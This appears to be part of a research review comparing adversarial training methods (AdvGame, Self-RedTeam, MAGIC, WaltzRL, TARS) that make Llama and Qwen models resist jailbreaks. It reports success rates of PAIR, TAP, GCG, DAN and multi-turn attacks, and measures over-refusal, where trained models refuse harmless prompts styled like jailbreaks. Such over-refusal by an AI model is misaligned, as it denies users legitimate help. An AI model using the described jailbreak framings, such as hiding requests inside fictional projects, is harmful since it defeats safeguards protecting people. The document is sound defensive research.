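A single test can differ from the training data in several ways. Egida's held-out prompts changed both topic and style, so the low attack success rate after DPO reflects the two changes together. LPA trained on no harmful requests, so every topic in its tests was new. WildJailbreak mostly tests new wording for AdvGame, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, because all three take their seed prompts from that dataset.

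Whether an attack method is new depends on what the defender was trained against. MAGIC's attacker was trained on examples of role play in its warm-up, so its defender may have been trained against prompts partly similar to DAN prompts, which rely on role play. AdvGame's attacker had no such warm-up.

Adaptive attacks also differ in the text they produce. PAIR and TAP use a language model to write readable prompts, much as AdvGame's attacker does, so this kind of text is familiar to a model trained with AdvGame. GCG also adapts to the model, but it produces strings of near-gibberish. DAN prompts don't adapt, but people wrote them in a style quite unlike a language model's rewording.

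### Adaptive attacks on AdvGame and Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG on HarmBench requests against three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using the benchmark's default settings. They also tried AdvGame's own attacker, which wrote ten prompts for each request without seeing any answers. It succeeded on a request if at least one of the ten prompts worked. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

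| Attack | Original Llama | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| AdvGame's attacker | 34.4 | 15.9 | 9.7 |

AdvGame's defender did far better than Self-RedTeam's against PAIR and TAP, but about the same against GCG. On Llama, the gap between GCG's success rates of 25.3% and 24.4% is three of the usual 320 test requests. The rates were also close on Qwen2.5-7B, where GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's advantage is therefore in readable attacks. But both methods cut GCG's success on Llama by about 40% without training on gibberish, so some of the robustness carries over to a very different kind of text.

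Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited AdvGame to readable attacks, arguing that a separate filter can catch gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A company that hosts a model can run such a filter, but someone who runs GCG on their own copy of Llama can leave it out.

The Self-RedTeam column also calls for caution because Paulus and colleagues trained that model themselves, probably from an abliterated Llama. A version built on the standard Llama might have done better. Liu and colleagues report no figure that would test this; their main table of adaptive and multi-turn attacks covers three sizes of Qwen2.5 and no Llama model.

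Three teams have measured how often the PAIR attack succeeds against Qwen2.5-7B before and after Self-RedTeam training. Liu and colleagues report that the success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. Testing the released model, Paulus and colleagues found a fall from 45.0% to 37.2%, and Wen and colleagues found a fall from 44.4% to 31.9%. The training helped in all three tests, but the reduction ranged from 7.8 to 12.5 percentage points, and the success rate after training was twice as high in Paulus and colleagues' test as in Liu and colleagues'.

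DAN prompts succeeded 42.0% of the time against a Llama defender trained with AdvGame, while PAIR succeeded only 9.1% of the time. The two tests use different requests, so the style of attack may not fully explain the gap. But both attacks use readable prompts, so the result does show that robustness to some readable attacks doesn't imply robustness to the rest. A developer who had tested this model only with PAIR and TAP would have missed its worst known weakness, and DAN prompts take no skill or computing to reuse.

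### Adaptive attacks on MAGIC

Wen and colleagues tested their Llama defender against five adaptive attacks, including AutoDAN-Turbo, which saves strategies that have worked and reuses them for later requests. They compared MAGIC with a simple safeguard that needs no training, in which the model reads its own answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. The results are attack success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

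| Attack | Original Llama | With self-check | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 26.7 | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| GCG | 20.6 | 15.0 | 13.4 |
| PAIR | 37.2 | 21.6 | 20.9 |
| TAP | 45.9 | 28.1 | 24.7 |
| AutoDAN | 34.7 | 23.4 | 20.3 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.7 | 35.3 | 26.6 |

The first row, for plain requests, helps separate resistance to jailbreaks from a general rise in safety. Before training, TAP's success rate was 19 points higher than that of a plain request, and AutoDAN-Turbo's was 33 points higher. After training, the gaps were about 8 and 10 points. So MAGIC did more than teach the model to refuse obvious requests, although four of the five methods still succeeded more often than a plain request.

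The self-check did almost as well as MAGIC against PAIR and clearly worse only against AutoDAN-Turbo, so a good part of MAGIC's gain against these attacks is available without any reinforcement learning. However, the self-check needs a second pass through the model for every answer, and anyone running their own copy can switch it off.

These figures don't show whether MAGIC or AdvGame is more robust, because the two were tested differently. Wen and colleagues allowed PAIR and TAP only three rounds of rewording by Qwen2.5-7B and ran a short GCG search. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the top score for harm. Paulus and colleagues used the default search settings and, at least for their own attacker, judged success with HarmBench's classifier. The difference in search settings or the difference in judging could by itself change the results by more than the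 gap between the two defenders.

Both papers used general-purpose attacks that predate their defences. An attack designed around the weaknesses of AdvGame or MAGIC might have a higher success rate than those reported.

### The training partner is an easy test

The attacker that trained alongside a defender is often one of the easier opponents for that defender, even though it was trained to beat it. Wen and colleagues had MAGIC's attacker rewrite 600 harmful requests once each, and compared it with the same model before attack training. The training raised the attacker's success rate from 25.0% to 35.8% against the original Llama, and from 37.3% to 58.0% against the original Qwen2.5-7B. But against a Qwen defender trained with MAGIC, the trained attacker succeeded in 9.0% of attempts and the untrained one in 10.5%.

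That last difference is nine requests out of 600, so the two attackers did about equally well. The trained attacker's advantage disappeared against the one model trained on its prompts. The AdvGame results on Llama are consistent with this. AdvGame's own attacker succeeded 9.7% of the time against the model trained alongside it, compared with 12.8% for TAP and 24.4% for GCG.

### Attacks over several turns

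Most of the training described so far uses single prompts, but a jailbreak can also develop over a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-4.1, then tested them on an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A 14B attacker limited to one message succeeded on 61.0% of HarmBench requests, while a version trained on conversations of up to three turns succeeded on 88.5%. With a 7B attacker, the rates were 55.5% and 88.5%. Extra turns give the attacker more chances as well as feedback, so the increase isn't purely because conversations are harder to defend.

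Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both tested their defenders with X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans a conversation and revises its messages as it proceeds. For each request, they tried ten plans, allowing three turns, and counted the request as broken if any plan worked.

| Qwen model and training | Requests tested | Before, ASR (%) | After, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) | 50 | 88.0 | 62.0 |
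| 7B, Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) | 50 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| 14B, Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) | 50 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| 7B, Self-RedTeam (Wen and colleagues) | 158 | 94.9 | 89.9 |
| 7B, MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | 158 | 94.9 | 85.4 |

Only the smallest model improved a lot. The 7B model's eight-point gain in the first test is a difference of four requests out of 50, which could easily be chance.

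Counting a request as broken if one attempt in ten succeeds is a strict standard that might hide an improvement in the average conversation. Wen and colleagues also report the share of all 1,580 planned conversations in which the attack succeeded. MAGIC lowered this share from 50.7% to 43.0%, while Self-RedTeam left it almost unchanged at 50.4%. By that measure, Self-RedTeam's defender was about as easy to break in conversation as the original model, even though its results on most single-turn tests had improved a lot.

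For this experiment, Wen and colleagues changed the attacker's system prompt so that it could respond to the defender's earlier replies, but gave it no examples of multi-turn attacks. Training against a better-prepared attacker might have produced a stronger defender. The results may also differ on Llama, which started out less robust than Qwen to some attacks and more robust to others.

Human testers can be a more severe test than automated conversations. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues found that human testers working over several turns got past defences that had scored well on automated single-turn tests.

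### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

A defender can only practise on the attacks it receives. In AdvGRPO, these had narrowed to little more than thrillers and crime novels.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the point in training where this narrowing begins. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, was trained with GRPO, and the defender, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, was trained with DPO. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Its reward was 1 if the defender gave a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

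To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole text. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for request $b$ after $u$ iterations. Attack diversity retention is then

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

so a value of 0.5 means that attacks on the same request are, on average, half as far apart as they were before training. Tava compared three runs: one that updated the defender after every second iteration, one that kept the defender frozen, and one that updated the defender but halved the attacker's learning rate.

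| Run | ADR at iteration 12 | ADR at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained defender | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-trained, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

By the end, the co-trained attacker was about as repetitive as the one with a frozen opponent, though halfway through it seemed to have kept most of its variety. The changing defender only delayed the narrowing, by roughly six iterations. The lower learning rate delayed it further, partly because that attacker also took longer to become successful.

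The reward is the most likely reason the attacks lack variety, because nothing in it favours different tricks over copies. If four of 16 attacks on a request succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Four near-copies of one trick get the same advantage as four different tricks, and a new idea that almost worked gets the same penalty as one that came nowhere close. Any disguise that works slightly better than the others therefore tends to spread.

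A modest advantage in success rate is enough for one opening to dominate the attacks. During iterations 7 to 12 of the co-trained run, attacks that began with the most common four words succeeded 35% of the time, and other attacks 21%. If each iteration multiplied the odds of using that opening by the ratio of the two rates, about 1.67, an opening found in 10% of attacks would reach 70% after six iterations. The actual increase was slower and less regular, but the most common opening still rose from 7–16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 to 83–88% in the last four iterations.

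Tava found several other signs that the reward made the attacks less diverse. From the first iteration, before any training had taken effect, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. New attacks that resembled an earlier success had a success rate 10 to 15 percentage points higher than those that resembled an earlier failure, whether or not the defender had just changed. The rule for choosing which attacks to train on made no noticeable difference. Longer attacks explained only part of the fall in the diversity score.

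This is still an association, because Tava did not change the reward to see whether variety returned. It also ran each of the three set-ups only once. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their diversity scores already differed by 0.16 at that point, so chance may explain part of the large gap at iteration 12. Neither model was a Llama.

### New words for the same trick

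Common measures of variety can miss the problem. In Tava's runs, attacks on the same request converged in meaning, but the overlap in their three-word phrases hardly changed because the attacker kept rewording the same idea.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got much the same result from their bonus for less predictable wording, applied to the first few tokens of each attack. A score for repeated phrases fell from 0.42 to 0.30 (lower means more varied), but the average distance in meaning rose only from 0.30 to 0.34. The attacker added documentaries, screenplays and training courses to its thrillers, but all of these still placed the harmful request inside a harmless-sounding project. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. Of the four kinds of novelty, the defender would have received new wording but hardly any new methods.

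Liu and colleagues report a better result for self-play. They sorted attacks into 35 tactics and calculated an effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to those the attacker rarely uses. This number was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Tava's results suggest some caution about that comparison, because the advantage of a changing opponent was large at one point in training and almost gone at another. The two studies also differ in what they measured, since Liu and colleagues looked at the spread of attacks across many requests and Tava mainly at the spread of attacks on the same request.

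### Does a narrow attacker leave the defender exposed?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect weaker gains against attacks the model was not trained on. Adversarial training is meant to prepare a model for the worst attack in some permitted set. If the attacker tries only a narrow range of those attacks, the defender can earn full reward by recognising that range, and training does not push it to change its response to the others. Both models' rewards may then level off, which looks like success. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the defender from the point where the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training might only fit the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

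Tava's co-trained defender shows that learning from recent attacks doesn't guarantee protection even against similar ones. From the eighth round on, the defender favoured the safe answer more than its starting version did in all of the last 20 training pairs checked in each update. The attacker still succeeded on 57% to 65% of its attempts in the final four rounds. Each defender update lasted only about 12 steps, so more training might have given better protection.

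There is less direct evidence that more varied attacks produce a more robust defender. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Paulus and colleagues let the attacker learn the required output format but not how to jailbreak. The resulting defender was almost as robust on HarmBench as one trained against an attacker that did learn to jailbreak, with an attack success rate of 5.1% instead of 4.7%. The gap was larger on WildJailbreak (16.6% instead of 8.5%) and DAN (15.0% instead of 10.3%). An attacker that improves during training seems to help on those two benchmarks, but this may be because its attacks are stronger, not because they are more varied.

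The benefit is harder to see on Llama. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of prompts, adding the same supervised data in both cases. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Test on Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 13.7 | 14.4 |
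| DAN | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Self-play's only clear advantage was on WildJailbreak, the test closest to its training data. On HarmBench and DAN, which are better tests of unfamiliar methods, the model trained without a live attacker did just as well. This may be because Llama often refused to write attacks during self-play, so its defender trained on fewer of them. Or training on plain harmful requests may already provide most of the protection that fixed tests can detect. Neither column includes an adaptive attack, against which training with a live attacker might help more.

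Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding the attacker for strategies that differ from its earlier ones, or giving it several system prompts. They also suggest adding outside jailbreaks to the defender's training, which would help even if the attacker stayed repetitive. Tava also favours changing the reward, since changing the defender or the learning rate only delayed the narrowing of the attacks. If a reward for novelty kept the attacks varied without making them less successful, researchers could train two otherwise similar Llama defenders, one on varied attacks and one on repetitive ones, and compare them on DAN and on an adaptive attack that neither was trained on.

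## What do the gains cost in helpfulness and computing?

Training Llama to withstand jailbreaks can also make it refuse harmless requests, write worse answers or lose general knowledge. The reinforcement learning methods barely reduced its knowledge, and their effect on answer quality depended on what the judge rewarded. The largest losses were on harmless requests written like jailbreaks. AdvGame's budget allowed for about 50 times as much GPU time as a run of Self-RedTeam.

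### Refusing a word or refusing a style

AdvGame made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts (69.9%, down from 98.8%) but more of XSTest's safe prompts (88.0%, up from 84.4%). Paulus and colleagues distinguish lexical over-refusal, in which the model reacts to an alarming word in an XSTest prompt, from structural over-refusal, in which it reacts to the jailbreak structure of a WildJailbreak prompt.

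The same training run can make a model less likely to refuse a harmless prompt because it contains a word like "shoot", but more likely to refuse one because it involves role play. The rise on XSTest was only nine prompts out of 250, which could be chance, but the fall on WildJailbreak was about 72 out of 250.

AdvGame's training curves support this explanation. The defender complied more often with the attacker's harmless prompts than with WildJailbreak's, so learning to answer the first kind had not taught it to answer the second. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding varied harmless prompts with a jailbreak's structure, which they left out to study the game by itself. MAGIC's attacker practised on such prompts, and its defender still answered about 96% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The IPO version of AdvGame answered 78.8% of them, with almost the same attack success rate on WildJailbreak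 as the DPO version, but it complied with 10.9% of plain HarmBench requests, compared with 3.1% for the DPO version.

Liu and colleagues found the same split in Self-RedTeam when they tested simpler versions of their method on Llama. All figures in the table are percentages. AlpacaEval 2 is the win rate against another model's answers, corrected for length, and IFEval is the share of prompts on which the model followed instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

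| Version | WildJailbreak, ASR | WildJailbreak, harmless answered | XSTest, safe answered | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 67.5 | 98.4 | 92.4 | 24.7 | 77.3 |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 2.4 | 52.8 | 98.5 | 23.3 | 70.1 |
| Self-play with hidden reasoning | 14.0 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 17.7 | 54.7 |
| Full method, with supervised data | 21.4 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 21.4 | 69.3 |
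| Fixed prompts, with supervised data | 25.9 | 94.1 | 95.6 | 22.6 | 68.1 |

Without hidden reasoning, the model answered nearly every XSTest prompt but refused almost half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It also had by far the lowest attack success rate on WildJailbreak. Each change that restored compliance also led to more harmful answers, so part of the apparent robustness came from refusing prompts because they were written like jailbreaks.

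Hidden reasoning had an even larger effect on the abliterated Llama, raising its compliance on the harmless WildJailbreak prompts from 47.0% to 91.8%. It made no difference on Qwen2.5-7B, where both versions answered about 95% of the prompts. The benefit may therefore depend on how readily the starting model refuses.

Both games caused less over-refusal on XSTest than latent adversarial training did in the same paper. A Llama model trained with the latter method answered one safe prompt in 250. Paulus and colleagues also tested the defender from *Lifelong Safety Alignment*. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 0.1% of the time, but it answered only 11.2% of the harmless prompts.

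### How many refusals for each harmful answer prevented?

An attack success rate and a compliance rate have different denominators, so a reader can't simply subtract one from the other. The cost depends on how many of the incoming prompts are harmful. Take 1,000 prompts written like jailbreaks, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless, and apply AdvGame's WildJailbreak rates:

- The attack success rate falls from 58.6% to 6.4%, so the 100 harmful prompts draw about 52 fewer harmful answers.
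- Compliance falls from 98.8% to 69.9%, so the model refuses about 260 more of the 900 harmless prompts.

That is five extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If a share $h$ of the prompts is harmful, the ratio is

$$\frac{28.9\,(1-h)}{52.2\,h},$$

where 28.9 and 52.2 are the two falls in percentage points. The next table gives the results for 1,000 prompts. The last column does the same calculation with Self-RedTeam's published rates, under which attack success fell by 46.1 points and compliance by 4.8.

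| Harmful share | Harmful answers prevented, AdvGame | Extra refusals, AdvGame | Refusals per harmful answer prevented, AdvGame | Refusals per harmful answer prevented, Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 261 | 145 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 52 | 260 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 5 | 286 | 55 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 289 | 553 | 104 |

AdvGame prevents more harmful answers than it adds refusals of harmless prompts only if more than about 36% of these prompts are harmful. A developer might accept five such refusals, or even 55, to prevent one answer that could help someone hurt people, but probably not to prevent a rude joke. Self-RedTeam appears to add far fewer refusals for each harmful answer it prevents, whatever the share of harmful prompts, although different judges scored the two columns. The second Self-RedTeam run, which Paulus and colleagues trained, refused far more harmless prompts than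 the published one.

These ratios apply only to prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Most users never write one, so the model would wrongly refuse a much smaller share of all traffic. The calculation also assumes one try per prompt. Attackers who fail can try again, and honest users can reword a refused request, so both columns of counts probably overstate the lasting effect.

### Chat quality and knowledge

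AdvGame improved Llama's answers to ordinary requests. Its score rose from 33.6 to 41.0 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests for which a language model grades the answers, and from 29.9 to 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Self-RedTeam lowered both scores in the table above. Neither method changed the MMLU score by more than half a point, but MMLU scores didn't reflect most of the damage that latent adversarial training did to Llama 2.

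The difference in chat quality probably comes from how each method rewards answers to harmless prompts. Self-RedTeam's reward discourages needless refusal but gives clumsy and excellent answers the same reward. AdvGame favors the more helpful of two answers, so quality has some influence throughout training. When Paulus and colleagues switched to GRPO and had the judge score each answer separately, Llama's Arena-Hard score fell to 20.7.

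Part of AdvGame's gain may come from training the model to write answers that language models rate highly, because a language model judged both the training and the test. The score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 28.2 to 26.4.

Self-play alone cut Llama's IFEval score by 22.6 points. Adding Self-RedTeam's supervised data recovered about two thirds of that loss and about half of the loss on AlpacaEval 2. Training on fixed prompts without the supervised data also lowered IFEval, to 59.6%, so playing the attacker can't be the main cause. Learning to reason in a special format is a more likely cause, since the version without hidden reasoning lost only seven points. The supervised examples let the model practise the format without changing how it answers.

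After the repair, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was higher, and the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 31.5% to 28.6%. With 448 questions, a drop of that size on GPQA could be chance. Liu and colleagues ran the knowledge tests with Llama's default chat template, so the scores may not show how well the model does when it reasons first.

The second Self-RedTeam run may well have left out the supervised data. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was 13.1, which is 52% below that of the abliterated Llama from which it probably started. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, the abliterated model lost 45% of its score without the supervised data and 17% with it. Leaving the data out would not explain the second run's many refusals, however, because the abliterated model refused fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts without the data than with it.

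### What does the training cost to run?

Liu and colleagues ran each experiment on four Nvidia H200 GPUs for two to four hours. The full method took 3 hours and 33 minutes on Llama, or about 14 GPU-hours. Paulus and colleagues used 16 H200s, eight to generate text and eight to train, and ended each run after 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever came first. Each run therefore used at most 768 GPU-hours.

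AdvGame needs more computing than Self-RedTeam at every stage. It trains two 8B models instead of one, and each seed can require six generated texts and five decisions by a 70B judge. Self-RedTeam generates at most one attack and one answer per seed, and a 7B classifier labels them. With the extra computing, AdvGame also produces a separate attacker that developers can use to test other models.

Self-play adds a moderate amount of training time. The model trains on the attacker's rewrites as well as its answers, which adds 50% more training samples. Without supervised data, self-play took 2 hours and 43 minutes on Llama, compared with 1 hour and 51 minutes for training on fixed prompts. Liu and colleagues report that self-play took 44% to 48% longer than fixed-prompt training across Llama and Qwen2.5-7B.

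With supervised data, self-play and training on fixed prompts took almost exactly the same time on Llama, but self-play still took 15% longer on Qwen. Computing is a weak reason to prefer fixed prompts. A stronger one is that, with the same supervised data, they made Llama about as robust as self-play did on most of the static tests. Both methods cost more than the single pass of DPO on collected jailbreaks, which took about $3 of computing for an 8B model.

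### WaltzRL: a second model that gives advice

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the attacker with a feedback model. Its method, WaltzRL, starts both this model and the conversation model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The conversation model answers the user, and the feedback model reasons about the answer and labels it unsafe, over-refusing or neither. If it finds either problem, it sends advice and the conversation model writes a new answer. Both models run after release, whereas AdvGame and Self-RedTeam release only a defender.

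The conversation model earns 1 for an answer that is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model earns

$$0.65\,\Delta\,\ell+0.25\,\ell+0.1\,m,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the conversation model's reward after the advice, $\ell$ is 1 if the feedback model's labels were correct and 0 if not, and $m$ is 1 if its output had the right format. Suppose the conversation model refuses a harmless question, and the feedback model correctly labels this as over-refusal and gives advice that leads to a helpful answer. Then $\Delta=1$ and the feedback model earns the full 1.0.

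The first stage of training updates only the feedback model, and the second updates both models. In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues drop the 0.25 term because most first answers are good by then, which makes the labels one-sided. Without that term, the reward doesn't favor correct silence over a false alarm when the first answer is good. Both earn 0.1, even if the false alarm spoils the answer, because a wrong label sets $\ell$ to zero and cancels the negative $\Delta$. Perhaps for this reason, the feedback model intervened on 43.1% of OR-Bench prompts after the second stage, up from 29.9% after the first. The second stage was still worthwhile because it cut refusals on that test from 35.1% to 9.9%.

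The table compares WaltzRL with simpler arrangements. The FORTRESS benchmark has both harmful and harmless prompts. The OR-Bench prompts come from its hard subset. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Arrangement | WildJailbreak, ASR | FORTRESS, ASR | OR-Bench, harmless refused | FORTRESS, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 39.0 | 40.4 | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| Original Llama with a safety filter | 16.0 | 11.0 | 48.7 | 11.0 |
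| Two models, no training | 19.4 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on one model | 13.2 | 22.8 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| WaltzRL | 4.6 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 5.4 |

A filter that replaces risky answers with refusals can only increase over-refusal, whereas advice can also turn a refusal into an answer. The effect of advice also depends on its content. When Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained Llama a stock sentence based on the correct labels, it still refused 28.2% of the OR-Bench prompts.

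However, reinforcement learning on a single Llama with the same reward achieved most of the fall in over-refusal, cutting OR-Bench refusals to 11.9%, two points above WaltzRL's rate. The feedback model contributed more to safety than to reducing over-refusal, especially on FORTRESS.

The OR-Bench result is also biased in the method's favor, because 10,000 of the 20,000 training prompts came from the same collection. Refusals barely changed on the harmless FORTRESS prompts. WildGuard supplied the training labels and also scored these tests. Zhang and colleagues tested no adaptive attacks.

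The choice of training prompts is more worrying. All the harmful ones were WildJailbreak attacks, while all the harmless ones came from OR-Bench, which rewrites harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound toxic. A model could therefore tell the two groups apart just by whether a prompt is structured like a jailbreak, and learn to refuse harmless prompts with that structure, as AdvGame's defender did. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts would reveal this, but Zhang and colleagues did not test on them.

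WaltzRL had little effect on general ability. MMLU went from 68.0% to 68.1%, although the training included no ordinary requests. Before training, the feedback model's advice interfered with 42.6% of the answers on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 37.2% to 32.2%. After training, it interfered with 6.7%, and the win rate was 35.3%.

Running the system takes more computing than that low rate suggests, because the feedback model has to process every answer and write out its reasoning, even when it then gives no feedback. Each intervention also adds a second answer. A host needs memory for a second 8B model as well, though anyone running their own copy can leave that model out.

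### TARS: reasoning before refusing

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce over-refusal by training a model to think about a request before deciding whether to answer. They applied their method, TARS, to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and used Llama models only for comparison, so its effect on Llama is unknown.

TARS starts with light fine-tuning on reasoning that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote in response to 1,000 harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues kept this stage short so that the model would still produce varied outputs for reinforcement learning to select from. They then trained the model with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. For a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 if a moderation service gives the answer a harm score below 0.1, and 1 minus the harm score otherwise. For a harmless prompt, a separate reward model scores how helpful the answer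 is. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests and half came from OR-Bench.

The harmless prompts were essential. When Kim and colleagues trained the model on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon reached its maximum, the model's reasoning got shorter, and it refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football. Safety Self-Play also trains Llama only on harmful requests, so it runs the same risk.

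Developers can also choose their trade-off by changing the mix. Kim and colleagues trained five versions in which harmful prompts made up between 10% and 90% of the data. A larger share made the model safer but increased refusals. A developer who expects few attacks, as in the lower rows of the worked example, could choose a smaller share.

Averaged over four attacks, including GCG and PAIR, TARS gave a better balance of safety and XSTest compliance than supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning without reasoning, all using the same prompts. It also did better than the much larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B. But XSTest measures only refusals of harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning helps with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The comparison of self-play with and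 without hidden reasoning is better evidence on that point.

Training took five to ten hours on four A6000s, an older and smaller type of GPU, but the reasoning means every answer takes more computing. On requests for hate speech, the model wrote an average of 290 tokens of reasoning before a 165-token answer, which nearly tripled the length of its output. On requests for advice that normally needs a professional, it wrote 457 tokens of reasoning before a 609-token answer. The reasoning also gives attackers a new target. When Kim and colleagues aimed GCG at it, about 31% of the outputs never reached the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model resisted the attack less often in those cases, 84% of the time compared with 93%.
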